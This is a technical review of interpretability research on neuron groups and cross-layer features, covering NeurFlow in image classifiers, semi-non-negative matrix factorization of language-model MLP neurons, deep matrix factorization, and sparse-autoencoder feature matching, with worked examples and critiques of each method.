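In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Its average is ½, and multiplying it by 2 gives 1, the full value of $y$. With several inputs, the attributions add up to $y(x) - y(0)$, because $\sum_i x_i \, \partial y(\alpha x)/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which $y$ changes with $\alpha$.

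The importance score of a lower neuron $s$ for $a$ replaces the integral by $N = 50$ steps and adds up the results over $a$'s top patches:

$$T(a, s, V_a) = \sum_{v \in V_a} \sum_{x,\,y} x \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial y\left(\tfrac{n}{N} x\right)}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ runs over the activations of $s$ at all positions of the patch and $y$ over those of $a$. The formula doesn't show whether the other neurons' activations shrink along with $x$ or stay fixed. If they stay fixed, each term approximates the change in $y$ from silencing $x$ alone, so the score is close to an ablation. If they shrink too, the score is ordinary integrated gradients.

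On either reading, the score tends to miss suppression, because it covers only the patches that activate $a$ most. Neurons that suppress $a$ are often inactive on those patches, which is partly why $a$ responds so strongly to them. In the five-neuron example, where $P = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - c)$, only the first input activates $P$, and $c$ is inactive there, so its score for $P$ is 0. Removing $c$ would make $P$ respond just as strongly to the second input. This would change the list of top inputs, so the original definition can detect the suppression.

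### Clustering patches, then neurons

To allow for polysemantic neurons, Cao and colleagues cluster each neuron's top 50 patches by similarity. They describe a patch by the average activation of each channel in the layer below and use agglomerative clustering, the kind of step-by-step merging that Watanabe applied to units. They choose the number of clusters using the silhouette score.

A lower neuron can matter to one of $a$'s meanings and not to another, so it gets a separate weight for each cluster $V_{a,j}$:

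$$w(a, s, V_{a,j}) = \frac{T(a, s, V_{a,j})}{\sum_{s' \in S_a} \left| T(a, s', V_{a,j}) \right|}$$

A second round of agglomerative clustering then groups the core neurons. It takes the clusters of each core neuron's top patches and merges those that produce similar average activations in the layer. Two neurons belong to the same group if each has a cluster in it. A neuron can belong to several groups if its clusters end up in different ones.

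The weight between a lower group $G$ and an upper group $G'$ is the sum of the weights between their members:

$$W(G, G') = \sum_{a \in G'} \sum_{s \in G} w(a, s, V_{a,G'})$$

where $V_{a,G'}$ is the cluster that puts $a$ into $G'$.

The method searches for the number of clusters starting at two, so it splits every neuron's patches, even if the neuron has a single meaning. Both halves should usually land in the same group. But the weights into each half add up to 1 in absolute value, so a neuron with two clusters in an upper group counts twice in that group's edges.

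### One neuron for cats and cars

Suppose an upper neuron adds up the activations of three lower neurons, which respond to fur, round shapes and metal. Its four top patches are two cat faces and two car fronts:

| | Fur | Round | Metal | Upper neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each cat face | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Each car front | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

All three lower neurons are core neurons. The upper neuron is a plain sum, so integrated gradients gives each lower neuron its activation as its score. Over the two cat faces, the scores are 6, 2 and 0, and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Over the two car fronts, the scores are 0, 4 and 4, and the weights are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The upper neuron thus depends mostly on fur in its cat meaning and equally on round shapes and metal in its car meaning, a difference that a single weight per neuron would hide.

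Now take the lower neurons' own patches. Those of the fur neuron show cats and those of the metal neuron show cars. The round neuron has two clusters, one of eyes and one of headlights. The eyes come with fur around them and the headlights with metal, so the second clustering produces the groups {fur, round} and {round, metal}. Summing the weights gives the edges:

| | Upper neuron, cat faces | Upper neuron, car fronts |
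|---|---|---|
| {fur, round} | 1 | 0.5 |
| {round, metal} | 0.25 | 1 |

The main links are right, but the columns add up to 1.25 and 1.5, even though each set of weights added up to 1. This happens because the round neuron is in both groups and contributes its full weight from each. The 0.5 link from the cat group to the car fronts comes entirely from headlights. The formula accounts for the upper neuron's meaning but not the lower neuron's, so every neuron with several meanings adds false links like this one.

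For each patch, one could credit the round neuron only to the group whose patches resemble it. This would remove the two false links and leave one edge of weight 1 for each group.

### Selected for the layer above, grouped within the layer

NeurFlow aligns layers as it selects neurons. It adds a neuron to the graph only if that neuron affects something already in the graph, a condition that separate factorization does not impose. In the five-neuron example, $a$ and $b$ always fire together, but only $a$ feeds $P$. A graph built backward from $P$ alone therefore includes $a$ but not $b$, whose score is 0.

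The grouping step does not use the layer above. If the class depends on both $P$ and $Q$, the method selects $a$ because it feeds $P$ and $b$ because it feeds $Q$. It then puts $a$ and $b$ in one group because they have the same top inputs, so the group feeds two unrelated neurons, as with NMF. A class such as "bee" presumably depends on many intermediate neurons, so this is likely to be the normal case in a real network. Comparing the neurons' outgoing weights $w$ as well as their patches would separate $a$ from $b$, and the method has already computed those weights.

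Cao and colleagues don't report how often a group feeds mainly one later group, or how this compares with groups from a separate factorization.

### Tests on ResNet50 and GoogLeNet

Most of the experiments concern the selection of neurons. Cao and colleagues took 50 target neurons from ten classes and compared each target's core neurons with 100 random sets of the same size. They repeated this for sets of 10, 30 and 50 neurons, for a total of 15,000 comparisons per layer. After removing each set, they counted how many of the target's 50 patches stayed on the list. On average, removing the core neurons displaced more patches than removing random ones in every layer tested. A few random sets displaced more than the core neurons did, but by a negligible margin.

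They conclude that their sets are near-optimal, but a comparison with random sets can't show that, because in a layer of 2,048 channels a random set of ten has only about a 5% chance of containing even one of the ten core neurons. Choosing the neurons with the largest weights to the target is a much stronger baseline, and it requires no patches or gradients. Over 100 targets, with sets of 16, NeurFlow's neurons left fewer of the 50 patches on the list than this baseline did, by 8.2 percentage points (about four patches) in ResNet50 and 1.3 points (less than one patch) in GoogLeNet. The score's advantage in ResNet50 is real but small, at least between adjacent convolutional layers. The score also works across whole blocks of layers, where there is no single weight to use instead.

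A second experiment, on 50 classes, masked either the core neurons or all the others, in one layer or in all layers down to a given depth. Masking the core neurons reduced accuracy far more than masking equally many random ones. The gap was widest at layer 5a of GoogLeNet, where accuracy fell almost to zero with the core neurons masked but hardly changed with random masking. Keeping only the core neurons preserved accuracy much better than keeping random ones, though the results were unstable with four or eight core neurons per target. In a further run on ten classes, keeping 20 or 24 per target caused negligible loss of accuracy.

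Masking the selected neurons is a more informative test than retaining only those neurons. The description doesn't specify which images the accuracy was measured on. If they were only images of the class in question, the retaining test is easy to pass, because a network reduced to the neurons that favor "bee" could score perfectly by answering "bee" to every image. Testing the reduced network on photographs of other classes would show whether it does this.

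The core neurons are also largely the ones that matter directly to the output. Their overlap with the neurons selected by NeuronMCT, an earlier method that ranks neurons by their importance to the prediction, had an $F_1$ score (where 1 means identical sets) of 0.72 in ResNet50 and 0.79 in GoogLeNet. This overlap supports the method, as Cao and colleagues argue, but it also means that one could find most of the same neurons without going back layer by layer. The main benefit of the layer-by-layer search is therefore the links.

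To test the links, they chose ten target neurons and, for each, removed 500 random sets of neurons from the layer below. They correlated the sum of the removed neurons' absolute scores with the effect on the target's list of patches. When they removed single neurons, the correlation was above 0.6 in every layer of both networks and almost perfect in some layers of ResNet50. It weakened as the sets grew toward 50 neurons. Integrated gradients did better than most other attribution methods in the same test, and about as well as Gradient SHAP, which took longer to compute.

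This ablation check is convincing for single neurons but less so for groups. Cao and colleagues summed absolute scores in the experiment, but the edge between two groups sums signed weights, so a supporting neuron and a suppressing neuron can cancel out in the graph even though both passed the test. They also tested whether to sum or average the weights in a group, but they used random groups of 1 to 50 neurons. Larger groups have larger sums and also do more damage when removed, so the sum would correlate with the damage even if the individual scores meant little. In neither experiment did they remove a group that NeurFlow found and check the effect on the groups above it.

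The selection is stable. Agglomerative clustering has no random start, and changing the number of top patches from 50 to other values between 30 and 190 kept at least 14 of the 16 core neurons the same on average. There was no test of whether a different sample of photographs would give the same neurons and groups.

### Bees, petals and green backgrounds

Another research group had looked for common words in image captions and found that ResNet50 associates flower petals with the class "bee". Captions can reveal only a correlation, so Cao and colleagues looked for the cause in the network. In one of the network's last blocks, the graph for "bee" has three groups of neurons, which they describe as pink petals, green background and the bee itself.

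To measure how strongly a group is present in an image $v$, they divide each neuron's activation $\phi_s(v)$ by its maximum over the patches and take the geometric mean:

$$M(v, G) = \left( \prod_{s \in G} \frac{\phi_s(v)}{\max \phi_s} \right)^{1/|G|}$$

This is zero if even one neuron is inactive. In practice, only the five neurons closest to the group's center are included, to limit the influence of outliers.

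Most of the images that the network misclassified as bees scored high for petals and green background. When Cao and colleagues masked the neuron groups for these features, the probabilities changed drastically and the network no longer classified the images as bees. Masking random neurons changed almost nothing. For each group, they also looked for the images whose "bee" score fell most when they masked it, and these images showed the group's feature.

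This last check matters most because the method selects neurons that affect the "bee" output, so masking any of its groups should lower that output, whatever the group responds to. The images with the largest drops are separate evidence that the petal group is related to petals. But masking a neuron removes its response to everything. In the cat and car example, masking {fur, round} would also disable the response to headlights. If the petal and bee groups share neurons, some of the effect of masking the petal group comes from disrupting the bee group. Painting over the petals in the misclassified photographs would be a cleaner test, and it needs no access to the network's neurons.

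Cao and colleagues also used GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, to name the groups and explain how they combine, for example in the graph for the great white shark. They gave it image patches from an upper group and several lower ones and prompted it to match their features. These explanations make the graph easier to read, but they describe what the patches have in common and can't confirm that one group feeds another.

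### Was NeurFlow the first?

Cao and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they are "the first to employ neuron groups as the fundamental units" for explaining a network's internal workings. This is wrong as stated, because Olah and colleagues used groups of neurons as the units of their diagrams seven years earlier, in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. The NeurFlow paper doesn't cite that article.

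Two years before the 2018 article, *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) described CNNVis, a visualization tool that draws a network as a graph with clusters of neurons as nodes. CNNVis lists each neuron's average activation on every class and clusters the neurons of a layer by these lists. Each edge between two clusters has two values, the average of the positive weights and the average of the negative ones. Liu and colleagues kept these separate because strong positive and negative weights could cancel in a combined average, as they can in NeurFlow's signed sums. *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) groups neurons that respond at the same places in the same images and draws how the groups interact to form higher-level concepts. Users can also switch on one group and see which later groups it triggers.

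A narrower claim would hold up better, namely that NeurFlow combines three features that none of the three earlier systems has together. It selects neurons automatically for a class, allows groups to share neurons, and uses attributions that Cao and colleagues checked by removing neurons. CNNVis puts each neuron in only one cluster and connects clusters by their weights, regardless of the image. The 2018 method explains a single photograph, and no test of its links has been published.

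Graphs for a whole class also appeared earlier, in *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019), which drew them for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in GoogLeNet, with single channels as nodes. For each image of a class, Summit records the most active channels in every layer. It also measures how much each earlier channel adds to each later one by applying the matching part of the later channel's filter to the earlier channel and taking the largest value in the result. The five earlier channels with the largest values count as influences on the later one. Summit adds up these records over all images of the class and uses PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages by their links, to pick out the channels that are both active and well connected.

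Taking the largest value favors channels that excite the later channel, so channels that suppress it seldom make the top five. Summit also doesn't measure whether a channel affects the class score. In its graph for the tench, a freshwater fish, one prominent channel responds to hands holding a fish, and Hohman and colleagues say that the prediction depends on it. The graph shows only that the channel is active on many photographs of tench and well connected to other active channels. Testing whether the network needs the hands to recognize the fish would require masking that channel, as Cao and colleagues did with the petals.

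## Neuron groups in language models and the hierarchy inside one layer

Many of the methods above rely on non-negative activations and on layers that feed mainly into the next one, but language models usually have neither.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all current ones are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector per token, and each layer adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it. This running sum is called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. If $h$ is the vector that the MLP receives, it computes

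$$a = \sigma(W_K h), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_V\, a = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

The entries of $a$ are the activations of the MLP's neurons, and $\sigma$ is a simple function applied to each entry. Row $i$ of $W_K$ determines what neuron $i$ responds to, and column $v_i$ of $W_V$ is the vector the neuron adds to the stream. Since later layers only add to the stream, a neuron in layer 20 can directly read what a neuron in layer 5 wrote.

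Neuron activations can be slightly negative in GPT-2 and strongly negative in Llama and Gemma, which multiply two signals to get each activation. A negative activation subtracts $v_i$ from the stream and can have its own meaning. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron in Gemma 2 that is positive on technical text with negations and negative on text about waiting or postponement. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a neuron that activates most positively on the English word "it" and most negatively on Russian nouns and pronouns.

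*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore describes ordinary NMF as unsuitable for neural network activations. This is true of most language models but too broad as a general claim, because NMF works well on networks with rectified linear units.

### Allowing negative weights

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, which appeared at the ACL conference in 2026, use semi-non-negative matrix factorization (SNMF). They collect the activations of one MLP layer in a matrix $A$, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and look for

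$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

Each column $z_i$ of $Z$ is a neuron group, whose weights can be positive or negative. Row $i$ of $Y$ shows how strongly each token expresses the group, so one can name the group by reading the tokens with the largest entries. Multiplying $z_i$ by $W_V$ gives $f_i = W_V z_i$, the direction the group adds to the residual stream.

Suppose a neuron has activations of 2, −1 and 0 on three tokens. If coefficients could be negative, one component could describe the neuron, with a positive coefficient for the first token and a negative one for the second. SNMF doesn't allow negative coefficients, so it needs two groups, one with a positive weight on the neuron and one with a negative weight. This suits the Gemma neuron, whose positive and negative activations have unrelated meanings. The disadvantage is that groups can again cancel each other. If the two groups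 make equal and opposite contributions on a token, the neuron is left at zero.

The algorithm alternates two updates:

$$Z \leftarrow A Y^\top (Y Y^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}, \qquad Y \leftarrow Y \circ \sqrt{\frac{[Z^\top A]_+ + [Z^\top Z]_-\, Y}{[Z^\top A]_- + [Z^\top Z]_+\, Y}}$$

Here $[X]_+$ keeps the positive entries of a matrix and $[X]_-$ keeps the absolute values of its negative entries, with zeros elsewhere. The first update solves a least-squares problem, with a small $\lambda$ for numerical stability. In the second update, the fraction is above 1 wherever raising an entry of $Y$ would reduce the error, and below 1 wherever lowering it would. All four terms are non-negative, so $Y$ stays non-negative.

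To make the groups sparse, a winner-take-all step keeps only the 1% of entries in each column of $Z$ with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, so each group has about 143 members. For GPT-2 Small, which has narrower layers, Shafran and colleagues keep 5%.

In the paper's appendix, $Y$ starts from uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and $Z$ from a normal distribution. The main text mistakenly swaps the two distributions, which would give $Y$ negative entries, so a reimplementation should follow the appendix.

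### Detecting and steering concepts

For the main experiments, Shafran and colleagues used 200 sentences that GPT-4o-mini had written, ten about each of 20 concepts. They extracted 100 to 400 groups from several layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small.

The first test was concept detection. GPT-4o-mini described each group from its top tokens, then wrote five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. For each sentence, the researchers took the highest cosine similarity between the group and any token's activations. A group's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the fitting sentences' average to the neutral sentences' average. More than 75% of the groups scored above zero in Llama and Gemma. In Llama, the average score was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in the last layer. If the logarithm is natural, these scores correspond to ratios of about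 20, 2.2 and 1.6.

These scores were similar to or better than those of large public sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and better than those of small SAEs that the researchers trained on the same 200 sentences. Both comparisons are slightly uneven. The public SAEs' descriptions came from a separate pipeline, and Shafran and colleagues note that SNMF's higher scores may come from better descriptions. The small SAEs had only 100 features each and trained poorly: their features were active almost everywhere or never. The researchers trained 252 of them to find usable ones.

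In the second test, steering, the researchers gave Llama and Gemma the prompt "I think that" and added a group's direction during generation. They generated eight completions for each combination of seven strengths and two signs, or 112 per group. GPT-4o-mini rated the text from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency, and only the best setting counted. On a sample of 50 ratings, its judgments had a correlation of 0.8 with those of humans.

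SNMF beat both kinds of SAE in every layer tested. It also often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activations for 72 neutral sentences from those for 72 sentences about the concept. The paper shows this comparison only in plots, but it lists SNMF's scores for Llama in a table. The harmonic mean of the concept and fluency scores, which has a maximum of 2, was 0.10 in the first layer, 0.31 in layer 16 and 0.45 in layer 23, the best of the five layers. Even in layer 23, steering was rather weak on average.

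In later layers, Shafran and colleagues described each feature by the words its direction promotes, then used steering to test whether adding the direction produces text about those words. This test is easier than it sounds, though equally so for every method. Steering also shows only how amplifying a group can change the output. Testing whether the model needs the group would require ablation, which they don't report.

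They call the 1% setting optimal for both tests, but their tables support this only for steering. For detection, keeping 10% gave a higher average in four of six layers. Three ways of initializing the matrices gave similar scores, and they take this as a sign of robustness. But two runs can produce different groups and still have similar average scores, so this doesn't show whether the groups would reappear after a restart.

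### Seven weekdays

SNMF can also run on its own output. After finding $A \approx Z_0 Y_0$, Shafran and colleagues factorize the groups themselves, $Z_0 \approx Z_1 Y_1$, with fewer groups than before, and then repeat this with $Z_1$. Going from 400 groups to 200, 100 and 50 forces specific groups to merge into broader ones. Gradient descent then adjusts all levels together to minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \lVert A - Z_L Y_L \cdots Y_1 Y_0 \rVert_F^2$$

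This produced a tree for GPT-2 Small on 200 sentences about units of time. The tree has groups for single days at the bottom, groups for the middle and end of the week above them, and a "day of week" group at the top.

The merging works because related groups share neurons. The researchers compared the strongest neurons in the groups for the seven days of the week and found some neurons shared by all seven. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the other five days, and randomly chosen groups shared few with any of the day groups.

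In GPT-2 Large, they amplified the core neurons and, separately, the neurons exclusive to each day. The table shows the effect of each on the logit (the model's score for a token before it turns scores into probabilities) of each day's name. The last row sums the two effects, which assumes that they are additive.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core neurons | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
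| Thursday's exclusive neurons | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 4.5 | −0.1 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Sum | 4.9 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 10.3 | 5.9 | 3.7 | 4.2 |

The core raises all seven days about equally, and the exclusive neurons distinguish Thursday from the rest. Together, they raise Thursday by 4.3 more than Wednesday, the day with the next-largest gain, which multiplies Thursday's probability relative to Wednesday's by over 70. The other days follow the same pattern, and 40 of the 42 effects that one day's exclusive neurons have on another day are negative. Tuesday's exclusive neurons work mostly by suppressing the other days, lowering each by at least 2.2 while raising "Tuesday" by only 0.5.

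This is good evidence that the groups reuse neurons in a meaningful way, but the experiment covers only the names of days. If the core neurons also raised "January" or "yesterday" by 5, they would represent time in general rather than weekdays.

A larger experiment by Shafran and colleagues is less convincing than it looks. They built two-level trees from 873 sentences about everyday things and their parts or members, and checked whether a parent group promotes the same words as its children. In Llama, 46% of the words the children promoted most were also among the parent's top 50, compared with 5% for unrelated groups. In Gemma, the figures were 37% and 0%. They conclude that the hierarchy is a property of the MLP, not an artifact of the factorization.

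But if each child belongs to only one parent, the least-squares solution makes the parent a weighted sum of its children. Adding two unrelated groups would also give a direction that promotes many of the top words of both. The children's top words hardly overlapped, much like those of random groups, so the parents could still be arbitrary mergers. A fairer control would merge random groups and measure how well each merged group covers its members' top words.

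### Why the tree is not a circuit

Even if the hierarchy is real, it lies within one layer. An MLP computes all its neurons at once from the same vector $h$, and none receives input from another neuron in the same layer. The "Monday" neurons therefore can't provide input to the "day of week" neurons, whatever their positions in the tree.

Suppose a layer has one neuron for any weekday, one for Monday and one for Tuesday, and we run it on the tokens "Monday" and "Tuesday":

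$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With two groups, an exact factorization is (1, 1, 0) for Monday and (1, 0, 1) for Tuesday. Factorizing these again with one group gives a parent proportional to (2, 1, 1), where the general neuron has twice the weight of each of the others. This parent is a coarser description of the same activations, so it doesn't show that the network assembles a weekday concept from the two specific days. The parent would be the same if the general neuron got its input directly from the word embeddings, the vectors that start the stream, or if the next layer used none of the three neurons.

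The tree's levels also needn't match the order of processing. A model might identify "some day of the week" in an early layer and the specific day in a later one, or the reverse. Factorizing one layer's activations can't distinguish these cases.

### Deep matrix factorization

The recursive procedure belongs to a family of methods that De Handschutter, Gillis and Siebert (2020), in *Deep Matrix Factorizations*, survey. Deep matrix factorization approximates one data matrix by a chain of factors,

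$$X \approx W_1 W_2 \cdots W_L H_L$$

by splitting $X \approx W_1 H_1$, then $H_1 \approx W_2 H_2$, and so on. Shafran and colleagues split the groups instead of the coefficients, which amounts to the same scheme applied to the transposed matrix. Early versions, known as multilayer factorization, stop after one pass, so later levels can't influence earlier ones. Deep versions go on to adjust all the factors, as Shafran and colleagues do with gradient descent.

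In a well-known example using photographs of faces, the first level separates poses, the second expressions and the third people. Such results depend on constraints like non-negativity or sparsity. Without them, one can replace $W_1$ by $W_1 Q$ and $W_2$ by $Q^{-1} W_2$ for any invertible matrix $Q$ without changing the fit, but the levels probably get a different interpretation. The chain could also collapse into a single matrix, because a product of matrices is itself a matrix.

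The terminology invites confusion, because this literature calls the levels "layers". *A Generalized Deep Non-negative Matrix Factorization Approach for SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), for example, reports that features of radar images grow more abstract in later layers, but these layers are successive factorizations of one dataset. For two layers of a neural network, the problem is

$$A^{(1)} \approx Z^{(1)} Y^{(1)}, \qquad A^{(2)} \approx Z^{(2)} Y^{(2)}$$

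Both $A^{(1)}$ and $A^{(2)}$ are measurements, and the trained network determines how the second depends on the first. In a deep factorization, only $X$ is a measurement. The algorithm chooses the intermediate matrices $H_1, H_2, \dots$ and the links $W_2, W_3, \dots$ to reproduce $X$, and the user sets the number of levels. A link in the tree for GPT-2 is therefore a fitted coefficient and contains no information about the weights between GPT-2's layers.

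### Groups across layers in later work

Shafran and colleagues factorize each layer separately and don't connect groups across layers. Later work with related methods also takes one layer at a time. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) factorizes each layer's MLP activations separately with SNMF to erase knowledge from language models. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) replaces single directions with regions of activation space, at one fixed layer of the residual stream.

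Shilov, Fel and colleagues do find groups that span layers, but without factorization, in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026). They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts and used activation times gradient to find the five neurons in each layer that most influenced the predicted token. They then linked neurons that were selected together more often than chance would predict, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting graph into "communities".

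One community has six neurons, one in each of six layers between layers 2 and 14, and promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". When Shilov and colleagues removed these six neurons, the median divergence from the model's normal predictions was 4.99. When they instead kept the community and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, except four that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts, the median divergence was only 0.053. Communities passed such tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline.

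The six neurons probably add similar information to the stream independently, rather than each building on those before it. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". On 100 prompts, with almost everything else in their layers switched off, removing any one of the neurons left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, compared with 4.56 when all six were removed. If each neuron depended on those before it, removing a necessary one would have disrupted the later ones. In this report's terms, redundant voting would be closer to persistence than to composition.

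In a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. This neuron may be a necessary step in a chain, or it may produce most of the community's effect alone. Shilov and colleagues leave open which communities compute something in steps and which only reinforce a signal. Their tests can't distinguish the two because they measure the final prediction.

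### What the weights between two MLPs would have to show

For SNMF groups, the residual stream suggests a direct measure. Lower group $i$ adds $W_V^{(1)} z_i^{(1)}$ to the stream, and the upper layer reads the stream through $W_K^{(2)}$. A simple score for the link to upper group $j$ is

$$T_{ji} = z_j^{(2)\top} \, W_K^{(2)} \, W_V^{(1)} \, z_i^{(1)}$$

A high score means the lower group pushes the upper group's neurons in the direction of their weights. High scores between an upper group and several different lower groups suggest composition, while a single high score with a similar group suggests persistence. With hundreds of groups in each layer, some scores will be high by chance, so one should compare them with the scores of shuffled groups.

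Suppose a lower group for Saturday adds (1, 0) to a two-dimensional stream, and one for Sunday adds (0, 1). An upper neuron that reads the stream with weights (1, 1) has a score of 1 with each group and responds to both weekend days. Another with weights (1, 0) has scores of 1 and 0 and responds only to Saturday. If the word embedding for "Saturday" had already added (1, 0) to the stream, both upper neurons would respond to "Saturday" even without the lower group, but the scores would be the same.

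High scores alone therefore do not show that the upper group depends on the lower one. The formula also leaves out attention, which can move or change the information on its way to the upper layer. It omits the rescaling of the stream before each MLP and the second matrix through which Llama and Gemma read the stream.

An ablation would deal with most of these problems. For every token $t$, one would subtract the lower group's contribution, $Y^{(1)}_{it} f_i$, from the stream, run the rest of the model and collect the upper layer's new activations. Solving again for $Y^{(2)}$ with $Z^{(2)}$ fixed would show which upper groups had weakened. If removing the Saturday and Sunday groups weakened a later weekend group but not the later Wednesday group, that would be evidence of composition between layers. Neither Shafran and colleagues nor Shilov and colleagues report such an experiment.

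## Matching features between layers and learning them jointly

Much of the research on how features carry over from one layer of a language model to the next uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of factorization. An SAE takes the vector $h$ at one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a layer, and computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

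The code $f$ has one non-negative entry per feature, and most entries are zero for any token. Row $w_i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when feature $i$ is active, and column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. Training minimizes the squared error between $h$ and $\hat h$ while keeping $f$ sparse. The direction $d_i$ corresponds to a neuron group in NMF, but its entries can be negative. There are also usually many more features than dimensions. A typical SAE for Gemma 2 2B has about 16,000 features for a stream with 2,304 dimensions.

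Researchers normally train one SAE per layer, so feature 500 in layer 8 doesn't correspond to feature 500 in layer 9. They can match the features afterwards or train a single dictionary on several layers at once. Both approaches benefit from the residual stream, where a direction written in layer 8 remains in layer 9 unless something cancels it. Two layers of an ordinary convolutional network have unrelated channels, so comparing their directions would be meaningless.

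### Nearest neighbour, assignment and transport

The simplest method matches each feature $i$ of the later layer to the earlier feature $k$ with the most similar direction. If all directions have length 1, the cosine similarity is a dot product, and the match is

$$m(i) = \arg\max_k \; d_i \cdot d'_k$$

where $d'_k$ is a direction in the earlier layer. Several later features can have the same match. One-to-one assignment rules this out by choosing the permutation $\pi$ with the largest total similarity:

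$$\max_{\pi} \; \sum_i d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

Optimal transport relaxes the one-to-one rule. It gives each feature some mass, for instance according to how active the feature is, and moves the mass of one layer to the other while minimizing the total distance the mass travels. A feature can then divide its mass among several partners.

The three methods can disagree even with two features per layer. Suppose the earlier layer has a feature for Saturday, with direction (1, 0), and one for Sunday, with direction (0, 1). The later layer has a Saturday feature and a weekend feature that leans towards Saturday:

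| | Earlier Saturday | Earlier Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| Later weekend (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Later Saturday (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

Nearest-neighbour matching links both later features, weekend and Saturday, to the earlier Saturday feature. Assignment links weekend to Sunday and the later Saturday feature to the earlier one, because the cosines for this pairing total 1.6 (0.6 + 1), compared with 0.8 (0.8 + 0) for the other. For transport, suppose each earlier feature has half of the earlier mass, while weekend has two thirds of the later mass and Saturday has one third. If the cost is 1 minus the cosine, the best plan sends a quarter of weekend's mass to Saturday and three quarters to Sunday.

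Only transport matches the weekend feature to both Saturday and Sunday, but the share of mass it assigns to each day does not measure how much that day contributes to the weekend feature. The weekend direction is closer to Saturday's, and most of its match comes from Sunday only because the later Saturday feature takes up most of the earlier Saturday feature's mass.

### How long do features last?

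Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, applied one-to-one assignment to SAEs of Gemma 2 2B and called the method SAE Match. In these SAEs, a feature is active only if its input exceeds a learned threshold $\theta_i$, and the thresholds grow with depth because the vectors in the stream get longer. Before matching, they multiply each direction by its threshold and divide the matching row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ by it, which leaves the SAE's output unchanged. For directions of length 1, the squared distance between two of these "folded" directions is

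$$\theta_i^2 + \theta_k'^2 - 2\,\theta_i\,\theta'_k \,(d_i \cdot d'_k)$$

so the matching depends on thresholds as well as angles. A language model that compared written descriptions of the matched features judged more pairs to have the same meaning with folding than without. Folding also reduced the squared distance between matched weights, but that is no surprise, because the distance was measured on the folded weights, which only the folded version minimizes.

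Almost no pairs had the same meaning in the first layers, and the share that did began to rise after layer 10. This is probably partly due to the SAEs, whose number of active features per token varies more across layers 0 to 4 (59 to 141) than across layers 5 to 24 (68 to 83). When Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs with more similar numbers of active features, the matched features reproduced the next layer's activations better. When they started from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers.

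They also tested the matches by skipping a layer. They encoded the stream with one layer's SAE, reordered the features by the matching, and decoded them with the next layer's SAE. From layer 10 onward, this increased the model's loss only slightly. However, encoding and decoding the same stream with a single SAE, without matching, worked at least as well. The experiment therefore shows that one layer changes the stream only a little, and is weak evidence for the individual matches.

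Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, matched features between layers by nearest neighbour. For each feature in the residual stream after a layer, they looked for the closest direction in each of the stream before the layer, the layer's attention output and its MLP output. A close match only in the earlier stream suggests that the layer passed the feature on. Close matches in both the earlier stream and the attention or MLP output suggest that the layer modified it, and a match only in the attention or MLP output suggests that the layer created it. Repeating the search layer by layer gives a "flow graph" of the feature's history.

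In Gemma 2 2B, many features in layers 0 to 5 had no active match anywhere. Features inherited from the previous layer became more common from layer 16 onward, and features that matched only the MLP became rarer after layer 18. The last layers therefore seem to create fewer new features.

To test causation, Laptev and colleagues subtracted a matched predecessor from the activations and checked whether the later feature switched off. Subtracting the closest match worked better than subtracting one chosen at random from the five closest. But subtracting a direction almost identical to the later feature's own will usually weaken that feature, even if the direction had another function in the model. Removing one predecessor had less effect when others were also active, a more informative result that suggests some features have more than one source.

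Flow graphs also improved steering, which is a practical reason to find related features whether or not one causes another. To suppress a topic such as scientific concepts, Laptev and colleagues weakened related features in many layers, which worked better than weakening only the ten features they had started from. Amplifying features in several layers made a topic more prominent but often made the text less coherent.

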